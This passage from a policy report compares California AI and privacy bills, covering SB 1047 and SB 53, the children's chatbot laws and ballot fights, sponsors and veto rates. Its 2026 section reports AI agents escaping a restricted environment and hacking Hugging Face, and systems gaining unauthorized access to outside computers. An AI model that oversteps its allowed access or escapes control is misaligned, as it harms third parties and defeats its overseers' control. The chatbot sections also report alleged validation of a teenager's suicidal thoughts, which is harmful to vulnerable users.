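|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 calculations | Similar |
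| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Only developers with over $500 million in revenue | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Write, follow and publish it | Kept |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | None | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
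| Liability for catastrophes | Developer must take reasonable care | No new liability | Dropped |
| Cloud companies | Must check certain customers | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services | Kept |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally | Employees who work on safety risks | Narrowed |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency, by regulation | The Legislature, on a department's advice | Weakened |
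| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Smaller but broader |
| CalCompute | Plan, if funded | Plan, if funded | Kept |

A fine of 10% of the computing cost would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, ten times the maximum fine under SB 53. But SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine before anyone is hurt. Wiener had dropped that power from SB 1047 after Anthropic objected to it in 2024.

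### The sponsors without the CAIS Action Fund

Three groups sponsored SB 53. Two of them, Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside spoke for the group on the bill.

Nathan Calvin had been the Action Fund's best-known advocate, explaining and defending SB 1047. He worked on SB 53 as Encode's vice president of state affairs and general counsel. Sneha Revanur of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security also worked on both bills.

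Neither the sponsors nor committee staff explained the fund's absence. The simplest explanation is that Calvin, the fund's main expert on the bill, had moved to a group that was already a sponsor. The sponsors may also have wanted to avoid another round of attacks on the Center for AI Safety and its donors, but nobody involved has said so. The fund is not listed among the bill's supporters either, but this is weak evidence that it did nothing, since the official lists for SB 178 and the Delete Act left out groups that had helped.

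The Center for AI Safety still had some influence. Committee staff quoted its director, Dan Hendrycks, on the danger of persuasive AI and cited its 2023 statement on extinction as evidence of expert concern. The center's AI Safety Newsletter explained the bill in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. When Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) celebrated the end of a "multi-year campaign" but credited only Wiener and the three current sponsors.

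SB 53 shared SB 1047's legislative author, its leading advocate and two of its three sponsors, so a change of sponsors can explain little of why SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 was signed.

### Companies and votes

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The company said it already did most of what the bill required, and that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from a rule that held its rivals to practices it already followed, though this does not make its argument wrong.

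In an open letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined the European Union's code of practice for AI or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

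The trade associations were less united than in 2024. Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, partly because of a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final text did not contain. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements so far but opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, and more protection for trade secrets.

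The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) gives an early count of 45 to 7, from before other members had added their votes. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8. SB 1047 had passed 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, so the weaker bill won 11 more votes in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate. Both bills had enough votes to pass, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

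### Whether the expert group gave the sponsors leverage

The sponsors had no ballot measure to threaten the companies with, but Governor Newsom had promised safety rules, chosen the experts himself and received their advice. A second veto would have meant rejecting a bill that followed his own group's report. The Secure AI Project pressed this point in a letter that matched four parts of SB 53 to passages from the report. *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office while the bill was on Newsom's desk, made the same argument.

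The argument seems to have worked. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the report a "roadmap" and wrote that the bill built on it. Li, whose criticism Nancy Pelosi had cited against SB 1047, joined Chayes and Cuéllar in a statement welcoming the new law. Their statement gave Newsom political cover with those who had urged him to veto SB 1047.

The report was much less useful for defending the bill's contents. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener still had to give up the audits. Opponents also quoted the report. The Chamber's coalition pointed out that the group had warned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

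That criticism also applied to Newsom. He had faulted SB 1047 for leaving out small models, then signed a bill that put its main duties on even fewer companies, and he did not return to the subject in his signing message. This suggests that the main argument in his veto message mattered less to his decision than the burdens SB 53 removed, especially liability, audits and the duty not to release unsafe models.

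Newsom might have signed a bill this light without any report. Other things also changed between the two decisions, including Anthropic's endorsement, new evidence about the risks and Congress's failure to act. The report probably made it hard for Newsom to reject every bill on the subject, while objections from industry, and perhaps from his own staff, limited how much the bill could require.

### The law in 2026

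The law's reporting rules soon proved not to cover the kind of event that had worried its supporters. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a restricted environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law also did not cover later cases in which systems from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers, or the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents.

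This is because the law's definitions count a model escaping control and breaking into a company's computers as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceived its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 version had also counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". If the Hugging Face intrusion caused a financial loss, that version might have required OpenAI to report it, so the September amendments may have weakened reporting in practice within a year.

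Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill's outside audits would have begun in 2026, though nobody can know whether they would have caught the problem in time. Newsom spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

It is still hard to judge how well companies comply. Their frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from public records requests. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027 and will not name companies. Until then, the public depends on what developers choose to reveal. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complained that developers' risk reports underestimate threats and leave out important incidents.

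New York and Illinois have also passed laws built on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out such laws, credits SB 53 with inspiring both. It calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 covers.

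The federal government still threatens the law. The Justice Department has an AI litigation task force whose targets include California's AI laws, according to Moses. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Newsom urged the Legislature in his signing message to align the state's rules with any future national standards that are at least as protective.

In 2026 California also began to restore some of what Wiener had given up. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider such an audit, but it does not settle the case. Starting in 2029, AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

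On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on these audit laws. He also told them to recommend, by November 16, whether California should require independent verification, auditors embedded in AI companies, emergency shutdown mechanisms and broader incident reporting. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, included annual audits and a shutdown requirement.

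## 2025 and 2026: children's chatbot bills and the return of the ballot measure

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed a bill about children and AI chatbots, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, and vetoed a stricter one, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064 and co-sponsored the CCPA and AB 2273, filed a ballot initiative a week later.

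Both bills regulated companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user across sessions. Some companies sell them as friends or romantic partners. Committee staff thought general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini could also fit the definition.

### The veto of AB 1064

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Senate had already removed several provisions that had drawn opposition and kept only the rules on the most harmful behavior.

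The remaining dispute was about the word "capable". A chatbot composes each reply afresh, so its maker can make a harmful answer unlikely but can hardly rule it out. An industry representative told Government Technology that the bill could cut teenagers off from tutoring and help in a crisis. Newsom agreed, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He called the conversations the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work with legislators on a new bill the next year. Common Sense Media would have objected much less to a ban, since it considers companion chatbots unsafe for anyone under 18.

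SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Common Sense Media supported the bill in July 2025 but withdrew its support before Newsom signed it. Early versions required independent audits, which legislators removed after hearing from the industry, according to the trade group TechNet.

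James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, blamed the veto on "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby" in the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). OpenAI's lobbyists were among the bill's opponents.

### Two initiatives on one subject

Common Sense Media's initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, took much of its wording from the vetoed bill. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, it would also have:

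- sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk and banned the most dangerous;
- required independent safety audits;
- stopped companies from training AI on children's conversations without consent;
- made schools ban smartphones during class time by July 2027;
- let a child who suffered actual harm claim $5,000 per violation up to $1 million, or three times the actual damages if that was more.

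The campaign started with $1 million and planned to begin collecting signatures in December. That month OpenAI filed its own initiative, which largely restated SB 243, according to CalMatters. Each initiative provided that if voters approved both, the one with more yes votes would take effect. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections.

A milder rival measure can weaken the threat of an initiative even if few voters prefer the rival. People who want some protection for children may vote for both measures, while skeptics may vote only for the milder one, which would then get more votes. The bargaining model used earlier for financial privacy illustrates this effect, again with invented numbers.

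Suppose SB 243 put the law at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the strict initiative would move it to 90. Alone, the initiative has a 60% chance of winning, so a public vote produces, on average,

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

If a campaign costs each side the equivalent of 10 points, both prefer any bill between 56 and 76 to a vote. Now suppose OpenAI's measure, which would leave the law at 30, cuts the strict measure's chance of taking effect to 35%. The average becomes

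0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 30 = 51,

and the settlement range falls to 41 through 61. OpenAI could gain this much by paying for signatures, without persuading a single voter that chatbots were safe. A win for its measure would also have made SB 243's approach harder for legislators to strengthen later.

### What the merger dropped

On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced that they had combined their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author of the text. The measure would have required companies to:

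- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to minors;
- provide parental controls, with alerts to parents about signs of self-harm;
- prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent;
- assess risks every year and undergo independent audits.

The merged text left out the right of injured children to sue. Only the attorney general could enforce the measure, Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported. The text also dropped the school phone ban and the provision closest to AB 1064, a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. OpenAI had little reason to care about phones in schools, but the change to private lawsuits mattered a good deal because the company was already facing several suits over users' deaths and delusions.

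Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the company wanted to build trust and that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and lawmakers. Common Sense Media avoided a contest that might have confused voters and got public backing for age checks and audits from a company that had fought its last bill. Steyer told Axios that, ideally, the Legislature would quickly pass something similar and save the cost of a campaign.

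The merged measure would have amended the state constitution, so it needed 874,641 valid signatures. Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* listed it as a statute needing 546,651. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because CalMatters corrected its article on this point and Padilla objected to putting the rules in the constitution. According to Ballotpedia, legislators could later have changed the law only by a two-thirds vote and only in ways consistent with it.

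### The groups left out of the talks

Other child-safety and consumer groups that had lobbied for AB 1064 alongside Common Sense Media learned that it had negotiated with OpenAI without them. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that in early 2026 two of these groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent legislators a letter of objections.

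They objected that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", a term that excluded mental and emotional distress. They also thought it would exempt AI companies from existing state consumer protections. John Bennett, who runs CITED, worried that the two-thirds rule would make it very hard to respond to new dangers as the technology changed.

Bennett also criticized the tactics, saying that a group that wants leverage usually files a stronger text than it expects to get and bargains down in the Legislature. Mactaggart had done this in 2018, but Common Sense Media had made its main concessions before collecting signatures. OpenAI was unlikely to give up more to avoid a measure it had already accepted, so the remaining threat was to other companies and to legislators who wanted to write the rules themselves.

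Common Sense Media replied that no state would have a stronger law of this kind, whether voters or legislators enacted it, but did not answer these objections directly. Steyer had earlier defended the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted for children by whatever political means were available.

The campaign's first recruiting emails to child-safety organizations caused further mistrust because they did not mention OpenAI's involvement, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In February Common Sense Media met with the critics, and the backers then put the measure on hold to negotiate with the Legislature.

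In March a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure completely. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, wrote that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. The signers argued that a company with that record should not write its own rules.

The measure was no longer much of a threat by then. The secretary of state had advised campaigns to submit their petitions by April 17 to leave time for checking a sample, and Mactaggart's campaign had taken from January to May 2018 to collect 629,000 signatures.

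### SB 1119

Legislators introduced a chatbot bill in each house in the spring: Padilla's SB 1119 in the Senate and Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan's AB 2023 in the Assembly. Assembly committee staff wrote that both built on the initiative's framework. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1119* (2026) records no opposing votes in any of the three Senate committees that heard Padilla's bill.

The three legislators then worked together on SB 1119 and named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. On August 31, 2026, the bill passed the Assembly 64 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 0 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on September 10 with 12 other bills on children's online safety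 (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The table compares the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, with the two proposals before it.

| Provision | AB 1064, vetoed | Merged initiative, shelved | SB 1119, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | No companion chatbots for minors if foreseeably capable of listed harms | No simulated romance, emotional manipulation or advertising aimed at children | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of harmful output, and no sale of children's data |
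| Age checks | Ban covered all users under 18 | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies use an age signal from the user's device, or protect everyone as a child |
| Audits | None | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general and injured children | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and injured children |
| Later amendment | Simple majority | Two-thirds of each house | Simple majority |

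SB 1119 addressed Newsom's objection by changing the legal test. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably do harm. SB 1119 instead requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent the harm, so companies that do can keep serving teenagers. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot cannot remember earlier conversations, send push notifications or talk to a child for more than two hours a day. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

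The groups left out of the January talks recovered much of what Common Sense Media had given up. The law covers severe psychological harm and lets families sue, and the Legislature can amend it by majority vote. But the right to sue is narrower than in the first initiative. A child must have suffered actual harm, and there is no minimum award. Emotional harm counts only if it is serious distress.

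### Who sponsored the law

SB 1119 had no outside sponsor on record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes it as sponsored by its author, the floor analysis lists its source as "Author", and Assembly staff called it "author-sponsored". Common Sense Media appears only on the Assembly committee's list of supporters, along with Encode AI, Children Now and the Los Angeles school district.

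The label is accurate in that no group could decide which amendments Padilla accepted, but it is little guide to where the ideas came from. The age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and audits had all been in the initiative that Common Sense Media wrote and OpenAI endorsed. Padilla may have had a reason to avoid naming either as sponsor, since several of the bill's supporters had just spent months attacking the agreement between the two organizations.

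### What the companies changed

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter sent in April, opposed the bill unless amended but called it a step in the right direction. The Chamber welcomed the subject's return to the Legislature, where all sides could take part, after ballot proposals that would have limited lawmakers' role.

OpenAI negotiated directly with the bill's three authors through Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks as saying they were sometimes heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Nobody has published a list of what each company asked for, but comparing the June 25 text with the final one shows what changed over the summer,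 and the committee's record of objections shows who had wanted similar changes.

| Subject | June 25 version | Final version | Who had wanted a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year, under the attorney general's rules | Every two years, with companies under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 | Chamber of Commerce, startups and Oakland Privacy |
| Punitive damages | Allowed | Dropped | Chamber of Commerce |
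| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Chamber of Commerce and startups |
| SB 243's rules for known minors | Kept alongside the new ones | Repealed | TechNet |
| Romance and emotional reliance | No specific ban | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent both | A teachers' union and children's advocates |
| Companies that bar minors | Same duties as others | Exempt from most duties | Anthropic |
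| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat, or a direct link to a crisis line instead | No one on the committee's record |

Some changes did not favor the companies, such as the ban on simulated romance, which had been a central demand of groups that thought the bill too weak. But the industry got most of the reductions in cost and legal risk. The new rule on alerts is important because a company can now meet its duty to alert by connecting a child to a crisis line without telling a parent.

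Forlini reported that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. Under the final text, any company that excludes children is exempt from the rules on design, advertising and audits, but it still has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Public prosecutors can enforce both duties.

### Model bills in other states

In other states, companies have helped write chatbot laws from the start. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the industry had contributed heavily to many of the state bills introduced in 2026. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were largely modeled on SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to the industry. Some of the new laws exempt most popular chatbots.

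SB 1119 lacks that loophole. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which TechNet complained includes general-purpose AI systems. The bill could therefore cover a 17-year-old using an ordinary assistant for homework. California's legislators seem to have conceded less than those in some other states, even though several of the same companies were lobbying them.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which favors regulation, thinks companies can't keep opposing every rule because the public fears AI. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Kak said their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

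### Whether the ballot threat mattered

The backers stopped their campaign more than six months before the final votes and never submitted any signatures. In 2003 and 2018, opponents settled when the signatures were ready and a deadline was days away. In August 2026, when the companies were bargaining over SB 1119, no initiative could reach voters before 2028, so the threat of a ballot measure can't explain the concessions they made that summer.

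Common Sense Media's initiative may have had an effect earlier. OpenAI lobbied against AB 1064 in 2025. It then responded to the initiative with a rival measure and later a merger of the two, which shows that it took the initiative seriously. By January it had accepted age checks, audits and limits on emotional manipulation. After endorsing those rules in public, OpenAI would have found it awkward to fight a bill that contained them.

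Filing an initiative does not have this effect by itself. CalMatters listed three other AI initiatives proposed for 2026. One would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of models it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. The other two targeted nonprofits that become for-profit companies, as OpenAI had planned to do. Their backers either withdrew them or failed to qualify them for the ballot, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had by then agreed to a version of OpenAI's restructuring. Unlike a typical filer, Common Sense Media had money, a known name and a popular subject.

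The bill was named after Adam Raine, whose death probably made it harder to vote against. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, publicly supported it. But they had already sued OpenAI when Newsom vetoed AB 1064, so the case cannot explain why he signed a bill 11 months later.

Public opinion has the same weakness as an explanation, because voters were already on the sponsors' side at the time of the veto. In polling that MultiState cited soon afterward, between 72% and 79% of respondents thought AI companies should be liable for various kinds of chatbot advice.

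The lawsuits fit the timing better, because they kept increasing after the veto. NPR counted at least 75 by September 2026, many involving children. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking for independent audits and public records of incidents. Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026. A company facing juries in many states has reason to want a law that defines reasonable precautions, although complying with SB 1119 does not shield a company from other claims.

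OpenAI's change of position went beyond chatbots. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to avoid a "patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, according to Constantin (2026), it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models hacked Hugging Face. O'Leary did not say the company was "happy to support" SB 1119 until the Legislature had passed it. The ballot fight may have been an early part of this change, but the lawsuits, the hack and the risk of harsher laws elsewhere would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction.

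Newsom's position changed least. In October 2025 he asked for a bill that built on SB 243 and did not amount to a ban, and he promised to help write one. SB 1119 met both conditions. He would probably have signed a similar bill even if nobody had filed an initiative, though perhaps with weaker audits and age checks, since those were the provisions OpenAI accepted during the ballot fight.

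## Sponsor type, leverage and coalition compared across the cases

Newsom signed SB 1119 after a ballot fight, a wave of lawsuits, a rewritten text and a change of position by OpenAI, so that case alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered. Comparing the campaigns helps somewhat, because a few sponsors had one of these advantages without the others. The last column of the table shows what was left of each text by late 2026.

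| Year and bill | Sponsor type | Source of the text | Leverage | Still opposed at the end | Outcome | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02, financial privacy | Consumer groups | Legislators' bills | None | Banks, insurers | Died in the Assembly under Davis | Much of it, in SB 1 |
| 2003, SB 1, financial privacy | Consumer groups, a lending executive | Speier's bill with Davis's changes | Signatures ready to file | Main trade groups neutral | Davis signed | All but part of the affiliate rules |
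| 2011–13, three electronic search bills | Civil liberties groups | Sponsors and Leno | None | Prosecutors (2012, 2013) | Brown vetoed all three | Main ideas, in SB 178 |
| 2015, SB 178, electronic searches | Civil liberties groups, newspaper publishers | Sponsors and Leno | None | Main police groups neutral | Brown signed | In force |
| 2018, AB 375 (CCPA) | Wealthy individual, children's group | Initiative, reworked in the Legislature | Enough signatures for the ballot | Internet companies objected but did not block it | Brown signed | Nearly all, with additions |
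| 2020, Proposition 24 | Wealthy individual | His campaign | Went to a public vote | ACLU, some consumer groups | Voters approved | In force |
| 2022, AB 2273, children's design code | Children's charities | British code | None | Five trade associations | Newsom signed | Courts blocked much of it, and AB 2246 replaced it |
| 2023, SB 362 (Delete Act) | Privacy nonprofit | An entrepreneur and the sponsor, from bills in Congress | None | Data brokers, advertisers | Newsom signed | In force |
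| 2024, SB 1047, AI safety | AI safety, youth and economic policy groups | Wiener's outline, sponsors' detail | None | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, members of Congress | Newsom vetoed | Some parts, in SB 53 |
| 2024, AB 3048, privacy setting | State privacy agency | Opt-out right in the CCPA | None | Chamber of Commerce and allies | Newsom vetoed | Browser rule, in AB 566 |
| 2025, AB 566, privacy setting | State privacy agency | AB 3048 without phones | None | Chamber, advertisers, Google (privately) | Newsom signed | Takes effect in 2027 |
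| 2025, SB 53, AI safety | AI safety, youth and economic policy groups | SB 1047 and the expert report | Governor's own expert report | Chamber, TechNet, other trade groups | Newsom signed | In force |
| 2025, AB 1064, chatbots | Children's group | Sponsor's proposal | None | OpenAI, trade groups | Newsom vetoed | Parts, in SB 1119 |
| 2025, SB 7, AI at work | Unions | Sponsor's proposal | Unions' political support | Chambers of commerce | Newsom vetoed | Main rule, in SB 947 |
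| 2026, SB 947, AI at work | Unions | Narrower SB 7 | Support for a presidential run | Business groups | Newsom signed | Too new to judge |
| 2026, SB 1119, chatbots | None on record | Merged initiative | Shelved initiative | Chamber in April, final position unclear | Newsom signed | Most duties start in July 2027 |

Governors signed nine of the 16 bills that reached them and vetoed seven.

### The ordinary veto rate

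Most bills the Legislature passes become law. Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills sent to him from 2019 through 2025, or 14% (Micheli, 2025, *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*).

| Year | Bills sent to Newsom | Vetoed | Share vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |

On the last day for decisions in 2026, before the vetoes could be totaled, CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) put the number of bills at 1,160. At his average rate, Newsom would have vetoed about 160 of them, a low share for California. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor’s Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) gives a 42-year average veto rate of 17.4%, with a low of just over 1% in Jerry Brown's first period in office and a high of 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger.

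Contested bills face a higher veto rate than the average bill. In 2024 Newsom vetoed about 18% of the nearly 1,000 bills that legislators passed in the final days of the session, compared with nearly 16% for the whole year (CalMatters, 2025). These figures imply that he vetoed only about one in 20 of the earlier bills. Legislators usually finish contested technology bills at the end of the session, so 18% is the fairer benchmark for them.

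Technology bills may do slightly worse still. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) lists 23 of the year's top technology bills, of which Newsom vetoed five, or 22%. That year's general veto rate would predict about three, and a random set of 23 bills would include five or more vetoes about one time in five. The list also selects prominent bills, which attract more opposition than obscure ones.

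The veto rate in the case table is 44%, about three times the usual rate, mainly because of how the cases came to attention. A veto makes a bill better known, and some of the vetoed bills are in the table because a later version became law.

### Sponsors that both won and lost

The best evidence that the type of sponsor matters is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the only bill in the table sponsored by the CAIS Action Fund, and signed SB 53, which the fund did not sponsor. But most of the people behind SB 1047 also worked on SB 53, and SB 53 was a much lighter bill.

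Sponsors that appear more than once have usually both won and lost.

| Sponsor | Became law | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU and EFF | SB 178 (2015) | SB 1434 (2012) |
| Common Sense Media | AB 375 (2018), AB 2273 (2022), AB 1709 (2026) | AB 1064 (2025) |
| Encode and Economic Security California Action | SB 53 (2025) | SB 1047 (2024) |
| State privacy agency | AB 566 (2025) | AB 3048 (2024) |
| Labor federation | SB 947 (2026) | SB 7 (2025) |

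Newsom has both signed and vetoed bills from each of these sponsors. He does not seem to have vetoed AB 1064 out of dislike for its sponsor, because 11 months later he signed AB 1709, another of its bills. That law bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 addictive features such as personalized feeds and autoplay, with penalties of up to $50,000 per affected child for knowing violations. According to Common Sense Media, no legislator voted against it.

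Kroeger found that bills sponsored by state agencies and cities pass more often than bills from other sponsors. The California Privacy Protection Agency sponsored both AB 3048 and AB 566, but Newsom vetoed AB 3048 even though he appoints the agency's chair. Government sponsors' advantage in Kroeger's data may come from routine bills that nobody opposes.

Micheli (2019), in *Sponsored Bills*, attributes the higher success rate of sponsored bills to the organized work behind them, such as lobbying coalitions, grassroots support and media campaigns. That explanation is reasonable, but it is less useful for comparing these cases, because nearly all of them had an organized campaign, including the vetoed ones.

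Wealthy individuals were the only type of sponsor to succeed in every case compared here. Chris Larsen's campaign led to a law in 2003, and Alastair Mactaggart won in 2018 and 2020. Their money mattered because it paid for ballot initiative signatures, so their success is evidence about leverage rather than sponsor type.

### Leverage with and without a ballot threat

SB 1 in 2003 and AB 375 in 2018 both passed under the threat of a ballot measure whose backers had more than enough signatures and a deadline only days away. Governors signed both bills. Of the 14 other bills that reached a governor, seven became law.

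Two out of two is better than seven out of 14, but it could easily be luck. Suppose the threat made no difference and nine of the 16 bills were going to be signed anyway. The probability that both bills with a ballot threat would be among those nine is

9/16 × 8/15 = 0.30.

The order of events in 2003 is much stronger evidence than the count, because SB 1 failed in committee twice that summer and passed only once the signatures were ready.

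However, a bill can become law without an active ballot threat, as SB 178, AB 2273, SB 362, AB 566, SB 53, SB 947 and SB 1119 all did. For SB 53, the only leverage was the governor's own expert report, which was weaker than a ballot threat.

In 2026, unions tried another kind of leverage by telling Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. He signed seven of the nine by the September 30 deadline. The timing also suited him because President Trump had met AI executives at the White House the day before and announced what he called a "morally binding" agreement on safety, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

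Seven out of nine is 78%, lower than the 86% of all bills that Newsom signed from 2019 through 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to the unions, whose bills face more opposition than most, but their record can be explained without a presidential campaign. Newsom vetoed two bills that would have protected health care workers. *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026) reports that he also rejected pension and work-from-home bills that month, which angered some unions.

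The unions' threat was also harder to judge than Mactaggart's, because an opponent can count signatures and look up a deadline. Newsom had to guess whether the unions would abandon him in 2028, possibly for a candidate they liked less. They could have made the same threat in 2025, when many people already expected him to run, and he vetoed SB 7 that year. The unions were more explicit by 2026, but the bill was also narrower, so it is hard to credit the threat alone.

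### Where the opponents stood

| Main opponents at the end | Became law | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, or no longer trying to stop the bill | SB 1, SB 178, AB 375 | None |
| Split | SB 53, SB 1119 | 2002 financial privacy bill, SB 1047 |
| Opposed | AB 2273, SB 362, AB 566, SB 947 | Search bills of 2012 and 2013, AB 3048, AB 1064, SB 7 |

All three bills whose main opponents stopped fighting them became law, which is the clearest pattern in the cases. But the opponents of two of them, SB 1 and AB 375, stood down largely because of the ballot threat. The main police groups stopped opposing the third bill, SB 178, in 2015 without such a threat.

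A partial split in industry did much less. The credit unions' support did not save the 2002 financial privacy bill, and neither Anthropic's partial approval nor Elon Musk's endorsement saved SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably made Newsom more likely to sign, but the company endorsed the bill because it had dropped the rules Anthropic disliked, so its support and the lighter text are not separate explanations for his signature.

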